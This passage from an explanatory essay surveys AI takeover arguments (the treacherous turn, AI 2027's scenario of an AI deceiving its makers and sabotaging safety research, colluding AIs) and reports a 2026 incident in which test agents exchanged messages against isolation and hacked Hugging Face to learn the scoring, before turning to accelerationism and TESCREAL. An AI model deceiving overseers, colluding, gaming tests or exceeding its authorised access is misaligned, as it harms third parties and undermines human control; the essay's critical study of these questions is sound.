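*Superintelligence* presents the argument in its most general form, naming no year and considering many kinds of machine. Bostrom supports the fifth premise with what he calls the treacherous turn. A weak system with inhumane goals has a reason to behave well, because people would otherwise correct it, and it turns on them once it is strong enough to win. A harmless system and a deceptive one would then behave the same way in tests, so good behaviour would be poor evidence of good goals, and the claim is hard to test. But a system is unlikely to become skilled at deception overnight, so clumsy attempts should come first, and researchers can look for those.

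Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, are much more confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, and nobody knows what goals result. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it provided energy, but people then invented sweeteners that provide none.

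The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that trained it and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as a guess but consider the ending a safe prediction, just as someone could predict that Deep Blue would win a chess game without knowing which moves it would make. Chess players start with equal forces, though, and a grandmaster with only a king can't beat a beginner who has all the pieces. A new AI system owns no factories, army or chips, so how it would get them matters to the prediction.

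*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) gives the most detailed answer, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Early in 2027 the company's AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals the model. About a year after automating coding, the company has a superintelligence. The AI's faults get worse along the way. At first it flatters people, because training rewarded answers that sounded good. Later it pursues outcomes its makers didn't intend, and eventually it deceives them deliberately. Staff catch it sabotaging safety research, and somebody quits and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

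In the "race" ending they carry on. The AI builds a successor that serves the AI's own goals, and the company and the government rely on it more and more because it is so useful. Robots build more robots. The United States and China agree to combine the goals of their AIs, unaware that neither AI serves its owners. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer method, which it has only a few months to test, and by luck the method works.

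In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, the co-author Eli Lifland explained why this AI stays inside the company, though most people would expect it to escape. The leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the ones still inside, and people who noticed it might unite against it. An AI that stays can first run the company's strategy and then advise the government. Lifland thought escaping made the most sense for an AI that couldn't shape its successor's goals and so had little to lose.

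This version answers the chess objection, because people give the AI its resources. It also weakens the fifth premise, because the committee sees the warning signs and could stop and correct the AI, but doesn't for fear of losing a race.

The plot also depends on a fourth premise, that one company is well ahead. Lifland said that OpenAI seemed to be leading when the team began writing in early 2024. The team later came to expect a closer race, but changing the plot to match would have affected the whole story. If three companies were level, people could use some AIs to watch for misbehaviour by others. But Lifland suspects that a two-month lead would matter a lot during very fast progress, and that AIs with similar goals might cooperate against people. He was unsure about both points.

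### What a scenario adds to an argument

Writing a scenario exposes gaps that an abstract argument can hide behind a phrase like "the system gains a decisive advantage." The writer has to decide who hands over what, and why nobody takes it back. The *AI 2027* team tried for a while to write a good ending that didn't depend on making AI safe within two or three months. They had trouble writing one that seemed realistic, because it required so much cooperation between rival governments.

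But each event that an author adds to a story can only make the whole story less likely, even though it often makes the story easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher estimate on average, although its scenario was only one of the ways the first could happen.

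Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that they are describing "one of many possible futures". Lifland told AXRP that many of the details were unlikely, and gave the AI's final goal as an example. In the story, the AI reflects on its conflicting drives and comes to value things like power and survival for their own sake. Lifland recalled that the team had given this outcome perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

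He also pointed out that a writer who always picks the most likely next event will produce a story that is too normal. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three, so a story with none is less likely than a story with at least one. This justifies including some surprises, but it doesn't make the particular ones the writer chooses probable.

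Another weakness is that the team supported the scenario's timeline much better than its AI takeover. They built numerical models of computing power, the date when AI would automate coding, and the speed of progress after that. They had no such model for alignment, the effort to give an AI the goals that its makers intend. Instead they listed possible goals, worked out a progression on a whiteboard, and mostly kept the view that the typical member had held at the start. Lifland said he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well.

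### How the pace of *AI 2027* compares with reality

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits with getting most things right. It also notes that he expected American limits on chip exports to China and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy to come two or three years later than they did, and that he predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. In the launch post for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were highly uncertain and hoped the new story would "rhyme with reality".

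The title of AI 2027 caused some confusion. In November 2025, the forecasters added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The medians were later because the forecasts had a long tail of later dates.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. But its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and AI was speeding up research less than the team had expected. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85. The top American companies were also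 closer together, with a lead of zero to two months instead of the scenario's three to nine.

The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. The team averaged over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent.

The team's forecasts then moved earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using it to write software. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that actual progress was at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise from 65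 per cent may not be due entirely to faster progress. The team also called its section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", since there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects under state direction.

The comparison changed again in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI is already speeding up research by as much as *AI 2027* predicted for five months later. The team now thinks that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. The team wrote the update in a hurry and says it may contain errors. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a blog post about these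 forecasts, puts the chance somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some readers treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

Even a doubled pace doesn't show that AI research could keep accelerating without more chips and staff. All of these grades also concern the first premise. As a reader commented under a copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, forecasts of benchmarks and revenue can be scored, but nobody yet has a comparable measure of whether a model is aligned. *AI 2027* could therefore be wrong about takeover even if its capability forecasts are exactly right.

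### The assumptions in 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined assumptions in the academic literature on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched the research databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and screening first the abstracts and then the papers more fully, they kept 81 peer-reviewed papers in English that dealt mainly with existential risk and AI's part in it. At least two of the three authors read each one.

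They found that many papers treat AI as a competitor that people must beat, and take success at games and benchmarks as a sign of general ability. Many also assume that AI will become conscious, sentient or self-aware. One predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Others give probabilities that nobody knows how to calculate, such as a 5 per cent chance of AGI within a few years. Almost none discuss the chips, data centres, investors and governments that AI depends on. Thorstad's paper is one of the few exceptions.

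The point about consciousness counts against the papers that rely on consciousness, but the five premises don't mention it. A system that steers toward an outcome could be dangerous whether or not it is conscious. The omission of chips and governments is a more serious problem, because the first and fourth premises depend on who can build such a system and who could stop it. This criticism applies less to *AI 2027*, which was published after the search and includes forecasts of computing power, security and government involvement.

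The review covers only articles in the two databases, so it doesn't assess the books by Bostrom or by Yudkowsky and Soares. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases don't cover every view in the field. They mostly write "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts, so a reader can't tell how common each assumption is.

They conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries" rather than plausible outcomes that policymakers must prioritize. That goes beyond what they found. An author who ignores electricity and politics hasn't shown that a takeover is plausible, but that doesn't make a takeover implausible.

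*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) similarly dismisses the warnings because their plot resembles religious prophecy. Thelot describes both as beginning with a flawed world and a warning, passing through trials and a threat to everyone's survival, and ending in rescue and paradise. Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. But the resemblance doesn't make any of the five premises less likely. It is also incomplete, since Yudkowsky and Soares's story doesn't end in paradise.

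### Sudden takeover and gradual collapse

Kasirzadeh accepts that AI might cause an existential catastrophe but questions the assumption that it would happen in a single event. She calls this usual view the decisive hypothesis, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for one decisive event rather than a series of setbacks that add up to something terrible. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

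She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. In this scenario, fake material has made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make more dangerous pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones haven't appeared in large numbers.

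None of these would end civilisation alone, but Kasirzadeh argues that they could do so by interacting. A failure in one part of a network can overload the next, and damage can circulate and grow, as when a single failed power station blacks out a region. Once the system passes a threshold, a shock it could have absorbed earlier brings it down.

This account doesn't need a superintelligence, a machine with inhumane goals or a decisive advantage, so a reader who rejects the takeover argument still has to consider it. But it depends on showing that society couldn't recover, which is difficult. Europe, for example, rebuilt after the Black Death killed a third or more of its people. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but she has to assume that each leaves society weaker than before. MISTER is also a detailed story with many parts, so the warning about vivid detail applies to it as much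 as to *AI 2027*.

The two hypotheses can also occur in one story. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people hand over their power gradually, over about two years, because each step makes their work easier. By 2030, when the AI suddenly kills them, they still formally approve some decisions but control very little.

### The agent incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find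 out how the test's scoring worked.

Christiano considers this incident an early form of what the takeover argument predicts. He thinks it unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except mainly that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He also thinks a group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

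METR's finding about the agents' aim supports a mild form of the third premise. Nobody had given the agents the goal of controlling another company's computers, but access to them was useful for the goal they had. The incident provides less evidence about the fourth premise, since the agents gained no lasting advantage.

The evidence on the fifth premise is mixed, because people did regain control, but only after the attack was over. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

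Others blame OpenAI's security. They argue that the agents did what a hacking test encourages and that OpenAI failed to confine them to the test. Even those who believe in a takeover accept part of this. The AI Futures Project had written in its scenario that by mid-2026 the leading company would be able to keep out criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. In August it judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet secure against current AI agents.

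Bareis and colleagues had criticised the phrase "going rogue" before these events. They list it with "apocalyptic" among the exaggerations that attract attention, and they object to descriptions of AI as an autonomous agent with no owner or infrastructure behind it. Their objection fits much of this case, because saying only that the agents "went rogue" leaves out that OpenAI chose the task, built the test environment and ran the agents. But the phrase is accurate in one respect, since the agents attacked a target that nobody had authorised.

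The two readings are compatible. Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, and their pursuit of information about the scoring explains why they tried. But the readings lead to different predictions. If poor security was the main problem, better isolation should end such incidents. If Christiano is right, more capable agents will look for ways around the isolation, and some will begin to hide their actions from the people in charge.

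## Transhumanist and accelerationist versions of the Singularity

Some people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence look forward to it, and a few want to bring it about as soon as possible. Transhumanists hope it will free people from ageing and death. Accelerationists want to speed up technology or capitalism, with goals that range from shorter working hours to the replacement of the human race.

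### The transhumanist promise

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but the movement dates from the late 1980s. The first organised transhumanists were the Extropians, who gathered around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Bell founded in California in 1988. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. The Extropians distrusted governments and expected free markets and new technology to let people live indefinitely. Some arranged to be frozen after death in the hope that future doctors could revive them.

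In 1991 an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" for anybody who believed in the Singularity, but the word later came to mean an activist who tries to bring it about. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which describes the Singularity as a secular event that would benefit the world and that its supporters should work toward. The same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute, hoping to hasten it. Within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be benevolent, and he turned to making such machines benevolent. By 2025 he was arguing that if anybody built a superintelligence, everyone would die.

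Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines rather than be left behind by them. In *The Singularity Is Near* he divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four are those of matter and energy, life, brains, and technology. He places the Singularity in the fifth, when human intelligence merges with the technology it has created. People would add more and more machinery to their brains until the biological part hardly mattered, and ageing would then no longer kill them. In the sixth epoch, intelligence spreads through the universe until the universe "wakes up".

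Whether anyone would survive such a merger is a philosophical question as well as a medical one. People who think the patient would survive usually imagine replacing the brain gradually. They argue that if a surgeon swapped one neuron for a device that behaved identically, the patient would notice nothing and would still be the same person. After billions of such operations, the patient would have a wholly artificial brain without having died at any step. But if a computer could run one copy of the patient's mind, it could run two. Both copies would remember being the patient, but they would be two people, so they couldn't both be the patient. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that this matters less than it seems, because what we should care about is whether somebody carries on our memories and character, though that may not be enough for a person who wants to escape death.

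The promise also gives people a reason not to delay superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year, roughly two-thirds of them from causes related to ageing. If superintelligence would end ageing, a year's delay would mean about 40 million more deaths, or half a per cent of the people now alive. For someone who counts only those now alive and gives each life equal weight, the delay is justified if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than half a percentage point. Such a person should wait if they think a year of safety research would cut that chance from 20 per cent to 19, but should hurry if they put the whole risk at 0.1 per cent.

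This calculation favours haste because it assumes that the machine would end ageing immediately and for everyone, though new treatments would need trials and might be expensive. It also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out but would lose very little if the cure came a year late.

### Land's runaway capitalism

Transhumanists want technology to serve people, whereas Nick Land, the philosopher most closely associated with accelerationism, thinks people serve technology. In the 1990s he taught at the University of Warwick in England, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French philosophy with science fiction and rave music. In a 1994 talk called "Meltdown", he said that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the earth. According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026),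 a reprinted *New Yorker* article, few people at the time understood what he meant.

Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* starts from two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. When a room gets too warm, it turns the heating down, so the temperature stays about the same. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. Land thinks commerce and industry have formed a positive feedback loop for centuries. Trade pays for machines, machines make more goods to trade, and the loop runs faster as the machines improve. In his account, markets eventually produce intelligence itself, and the loop can then run without people. He writes that mankind is the loop's "temporary host, not its master".

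Land therefore sees an intelligence explosion as the latest stage of capitalism, not a separate process. He doesn't expect humanity to benefit. The best-known line of "Meltdown" is "Nothing human makes it out of the near future", which he did not mean as a warning.

Land took much of this from the left. In 1848 Marx said he favoured free trade because it would set workers against employers and so hasten the revolution. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari suggested that the revolutionary path might be to go further into the market and "accelerate the process". The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" for such ideas, which he disapproved of. According to an essay in the art journal e-flux, he was thinking of French writers of the 1970s who wanted to break through capitalism's limits by turning capitalism against itself. Land still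 wanted to accelerate capitalism, but no longer as a route to revolution. By 2012, living in Shanghai, he had concluded that democracy was the main obstacle to acceleration, and his essay "The Dark Enlightenment" gave a name to neoreaction, an online movement that wants to replace democracies with states run like companies.

Like the loop in AI research, Land's loop could fade instead of running away. Economic history doesn't fit his picture well either. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, cars and computers. That growth is exponential, but its rate hasn't risen. Machines that replaced researchers and workers might change this, since the supply of people would no longer limit growth. In that case, though, Land's forecast depends on the same uncertain evidence about AI as everyone else's, and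 his theory of capitalism adds little.

His word "host" also exaggerates how little control people have. Between 1914 and 1945, wars and tariffs shrank world trade as a share of output, and the share took decades to recover. That was a disaster, but it shows governments can interrupt the loop.

Even if nobody can stop the process, it doesn't follow that anyone should help it along, because help makes no difference to something that is bound to happen anyway. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, quotes Land as saying in 2025 that the acceleration "isn't progress" and that the only choice left is to cooperate with what is happening. This advice is about how to live with the inevitable and gives no reason to want it.

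Land's predictions have a mixed record. In 1994 he preferred neural networks, which learn from examples, to AI that follows rules written by programmers, and neural networks did become the dominant approach. But Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* also reports that he told the *Guardian* in 1995 that a "really big upheaval" was coming in 1996. His group then expected great things from the millennium bug. It also hoped that the internet would dissolve individual identity into anonymous swarms, but Facebook reinforced individual identity instead.

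### Hyperstition

Land's group also had a theory of how predictions affect the future. It called an idea that helps to make itself real a "hyperstition", combining "hype" and "superstition", according to Avanessian and Hennig in *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?* A hyperstition may start out false, but unlike a superstition, it becomes true because people act on it.

In *Hyperstition* (2009), an interview with Delphi Carstens, Land's main example is cyberspace. Novelists imagined a world inside computer networks, investors liked the idea, and their money helped build something like it. His other example is Jerusalem. Believers held that the city had a special place in world history, and it came to have one because they gave it money and fought over it for centuries.

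Sociologists have studied the ordinary form of this since 1948, when Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy. A false rumour spreads that a bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and since no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the bank fails. Land suggests that people could also produce such prophecies on purpose, in what he calls an experimental science. He also claims that the ideas come from the future. In 1993 he described the history of capitalism as an "invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from human resources, and he still says that he means such things literally. His examples don't support this, because the rumour came before the bank run and the novels came before the investment, so ordinary causes are enough to explain them.

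His examples are also all successes. Many exciting ideas attracted believers and money and then came to nothing, including commercial airships and the upheaval of 1996. Land told Carstens that hyperstition works under "favorable" circumstances that need further investigation. Until someone specifies those circumstances, people can use the theory only to identify ideas that have already succeeded.

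The weaker claim still matters for AI. If enough investors believe that superintelligence is coming, their money may bring it closer, though how far this has happened would have to be measured. Warnings could have the same effect, because a machine powerful enough to end the world also seems valuable. They could also lead to a ban that prevents what they predict. Belief can attract money for chips and researchers, but neither belief nor competition can turn diminishing improvements into an intelligence explosion.

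### The left version

In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published the "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", which tried to reclaim acceleration from Land. They argued that he had confused speed with progress. In their view, capitalism moves fast but in a narrow direction. It produces slightly better phones and leaves people working long hours at jobs machines could do, partly because low wages make them cheaper than machines. They wanted the left to take over the technology capitalism had built and use it for common purposes.

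One of their models was Cybersyn, a project of Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile in the early 1970s. It linked factories to a central control room by telex so that officials could respond to shortages within days. The military coup of 1973 ended it. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams demanded, among other things, full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income for everyone. In their version, faster automation benefits the people who now have to work for a living, and humans stay human but have more free time.

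Land replies that a left accelerationism can't succeed, because anything able to keep acceleration going must "by essence" be capital. This makes his claim true by definition and removes most of its content. The US government funded the computer network that became the internet, and the Soviet Union industrialised very quickly without private investors. Either these are counterexamples, or they count as capital, in which case Srnicek and Williams can accept the label and still ask who should own the machines.

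His claim that the movement turned back into traditional socialist politics is better supported. Trade unions were already campaigning for shorter hours in the nineteenth century, and supporting a basic income doesn't require any particular view of acceleration. Marxists also object, mainly because machines designed for profit may be hard to adapt to other uses.

Neo-Nazis, who have nothing to do with either side, also use "accelerationism" for a plan to bring about social collapse through terrorism.

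### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. The most prominent founder of e/acc called himself Beff Jezos, and *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

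Its founders drew on thermodynamics. Some physicists think that matter tends to organise itself in ways that make it better at taking in energy and giving it off as heat, as living things do. The founders inferred that civilisation should use more energy and produce more intelligence, because the universe is going that way anyway. They also said they had no particular allegiance to biological life.

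The physics is disputed, but even if it were settled, the argument would fail, because nature's tendency toward something doesn't make it worth wanting. Wildfires also turn stored energy into heat very effectively, but that isn't a reason to start them.

The investor Marc Andreessen brought a friendlier version to a much larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He called for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to keep what he called the techno-capital upward spiral going forever. He credited Land with the idea of a techno-capital machine and included him among his "patron saints", but reversed Land's conclusion, insisting that the machine works for people and may be the most pro-human thing there is.

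Both men describe the same process, but they disagree about whether it will continue to depend on human workers. For two centuries machines have mostly raised wages, because somebody had to run them and a worker with a better machine produced more. This history supports Andreessen's view as long as firms need workers. If AI could do all the work, firms would no longer have that reason to pay people, and the outcome could be closer to Pueyo's scenario, in which the market still works well but wages fall to nothing. Andreessen would then need another reason to expect the benefits to reach everybody, such as cheap goods or taxes on the owners.

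Andreessen also argued that slowing AI down causes deaths, and called the deaths AI could have prevented a form of murder. He makes the transhumanist calculation but leaves out the risk. His manifesto lists existential risk among the ideas that hold progress back. Third Bit (2026), a hostile blog, complains that he attacked anyone who thought people should weigh the risks of technology against its benefits. The complaint is fair on this point, since nobody can tell whether delay would cause more deaths than it prevents without estimating both.

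| Version | What should speed up | Who benefits | What becomes of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Computing, medicine and AI | Everyone who lives long enough | They merge with machines and stop dying of old age |
| Land | Capitalism and machine intelligence, as one process | The process itself | Machines replace them |
| Srnicek and Williams | Automation under common control | People who have to work for a living | They stay human and work less |
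| Effective accelerationism | Energy use and intelligence | Intelligence of any kind | They may give way to other minds |
| Andreessen | Technology and markets | Everyone, he says | They stay in charge and live longer, richer lives |

The evidence for Land's influence on Silicon Valley mostly shows interest in him, though journalists often describe him as a major influence there. Andreessen has called Land his favourite philosopher, and people at Andreessen's firm discussed him on its podcast (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring the Situation #3*). About a hundred people came to a party for him in San Francisco, and many of the young people around him later that evening said that they worked for AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Kritik Bakış describes them as starstruck, but their questions were vague and didn't suggest particularly right-wing views. When Compact asked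 Land how much influence he had in the industry, he said he had no idea and wasn't in regular contact with anyone there. AI companies also have ample commercial reasons to build better models, regardless of his writing.

### Is it religion in technical form?

The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". In *Accelerating into the singularity*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan is also inclined to call it a techno-religion, but he thinks it is more useful to ask why the idea appeals to people.

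The scholar Robert Geraci made the most careful version of the charge in 2008, when he introduced the term "Apocalyptic AI" for the work of Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others. In religion, an apocalypse is a revelation that the present world will soon end and a new one will replace it. Scholars had found that ancient apocalyptic writers divide the world sharply into good and bad, interpret events as signs, and claim to reveal hidden knowledge. Geraci found all three features in the books about AI. In those books, the bad world is the body, which is slow and ignorant, and the good one is a realm of pure mind where knowledge has no limits.

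Other critics trace the plot to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian monk who divided history into three ages corresponding to the Christian Trinity. The age of the Father was the time of the Old Testament, and the age of the Son was the time of the Church and its clergy. In the age of the Spirit, which he thought was close, people would receive spiritual knowledge directly. The historian David Noble argued that this expectation encouraged later Christians to see improvements in the practical arts as preparation for the final age. One critic has since matched Kurzweil's epochs with Joachim's ages, assigning the creation of matter and life to the Father, the human mind and its tools to the Son, and the merger with machines to the Spirit.

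The main parallels are these:

- **Stages.** History moves through a fixed series of stages toward a goal.
- **Nearness.** The last stage is about to begin, so the present generation is special.
- **The body.** Flesh is a limit to escape, whether by resurrection or by moving the mind into a machine.
- **A supreme being.** Something of almost unlimited knowledge and power decides what happens to everyone. Martine Rothblatt, who founded a transhumanist religion called Terasem, says outright that people are making God through technology.
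- **Signs.** Those who know how to read the evidence can see the end coming, in scripture or in graphs of computing power.

Some of these parallels are looser than they look. A critic who chooses where to divide the six epochs can fit them to three ages, but could fit them to two or four about as well. Anyone who predicts an enormous change soon, including climate scientists, will also write about signs and the importance of the present. To show that Kurzweil's ideas descend from Christian ones, rather than resemble them, a historian would have to show how the Christian ideas reached him. Compact describes one possible route. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin taught that the universe was moving toward an "Omega Point" of divine unity, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan took up his ideas, and *Wired* magazine made McLuhan its patron saint. This route is a plausible source for Silicon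 Valley's general mood, but a less plausible one for Good's argument, which is about who can design machines.

Even proving where the idea of the Singularity came from wouldn't settle whether it will happen, and rejecting the idea because of its origin would again be the genetic fallacy. Kurzweil answers the charge by saying that his predictions come from data on computing. This is the right kind of reply, although the data are much better evidence for his predictions about chips than for those about immortality.

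The comparison is more useful for explaining believers' fervour. A person who expects either eternal life or extinction within a few decades will find most other causes trivial. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence is reason enough to believe, since the reward would be infinite. The wager fits people who say that a minute chance of superintelligence should outweigh everything else, but not someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, since people buy insurance against much smaller risks.

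The hope of being rescued may also explain why people set dates, since it gives them a motive to choose one they could live to see. Some of Joachim's followers calculated that the age of the Spirit would begin in 1260. When the year passed without it, the Franciscan chronicler Salimbene gave up the doctrine and resolved to believe only what he saw. Kurzweil has taken large numbers of supplements in the hope of living to see the Singularity, which he expects in 2045, when he would be 97.

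But a motive isn't proof of bias, and forecasters differ in how they treat their dates. How people respond to a failed prediction is better evidence of whether they are forecasting than their story's resemblance to the Book of Revelation. Kurzweil has kept to 2045 for two decades, whereas a prophet who always needed the end to be near would have kept moving the date. The AI Futures Project compared its scenario with events and published what it got wrong.

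Religious language doesn't show which side somebody is on, either. The investor Peter Thiel has lectured on the Antichrist and argues that the real danger comes from the pursuit of safety, which could lead to a world government. Conrad Flynn, a podcaster, told Tucker Carlson's audience that people in the AI industry were trying to conjure demons. Land doesn't regard the comparison to demons as a criticism. He told Compact that building superintelligence wasn't separate from a spiritual realm full of demons, and complained that Thiel's view of history wasn't religious enough.

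### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a more recent genealogy with a political charge attached. They proposed the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. As DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells it out, the letters stand for seven ideologies:

- **Transhumanism**, which would use technology to overcome biological limits.
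- **Extropianism**, its libertarian branch of the late 1980s and 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism**, which works to bring about a beneficial Singularity.
- **Cosmism**, which wants humanity or its successors to spread through the universe and transform it.
- **Rationalist ideology**, the outlook of an online community, formed largely around Yudkowsky's writings, that tries to reason better.
- **Effective altruism**, which looks for the ways to do the most good.
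- **Longtermism**, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies motivate much of the effort to build AGI and have roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread in the movement. In their view, the movement builds systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and talks about safety and benefit to humanity to avoid responsibility.

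Several people connect these groups. Yudkowsky took part in the Extropians' online discussions, founded the Singularity Institute and then started LessWrong, the rationalists' main website. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his work on existential risk became a foundation of longtermism. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI", also wrote a cosmist manifesto. These circles also helped DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, find funding. Its founders met Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit in 2010, when most AI researchers didn't take AGI seriously.

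The link to eugenics begins with Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" just before serving as president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Writing about the later movement, Current Affairs quotes Bostrom's conclusion that there are "no compelling reasons" to resist genetic intervention to select the best children, and calls "human enhancement" a euphemism for eugenics without coercion.

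Eugenics was a crime in large part because it was coercive. American states sterilised tens of thousands of people by force, and Nazi Germany sterilised and murdered many more. Transhumanists generally want parents to choose for themselves, and Bostrom has suggested that if enhancement made society too unequal, the state could pay for it. Critics can answer that someone who talks about "the best children" is still ranking people. Voluntary choices can also come under pressure, and Bostrom wrote that reluctant parents might join in so that their child would not be at a disadvantage. This is a serious argument about genetic selection, but it has little to do with language models, because a programmer can want to build AGI without having any opinion about selecting embryos.

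It is also harder to show that these ideologies caused the pursuit of AGI. At most, they explain why certain people started early. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip people and take control, decades before the Extropians existed, and the founders of AI research aimed for general intelligence in the 1950s. The prospect of selling a machine that can do any office job would attract investors who had never heard of cosmism.

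Systems can also discriminate when their makers have no utopian ideology. Current Affairs describes Google search results that insulted black women and facial recognition that governments can use to identify Uyghurs. Those products had narrow purposes, and their makers were selling advertising or surveillance.

The most common objection to the TESCREAL thesis is that it groups people who oppose one another. Andreessen counts fear of existential risk among the enemies of progress, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Effective accelerationists named their movement to mock effective altruists. Accelerationism is not one of the seven ideologies in the acronym, and Land, who expects nothing good for humanity, fits poorly in a "bundle" that promises utopia.

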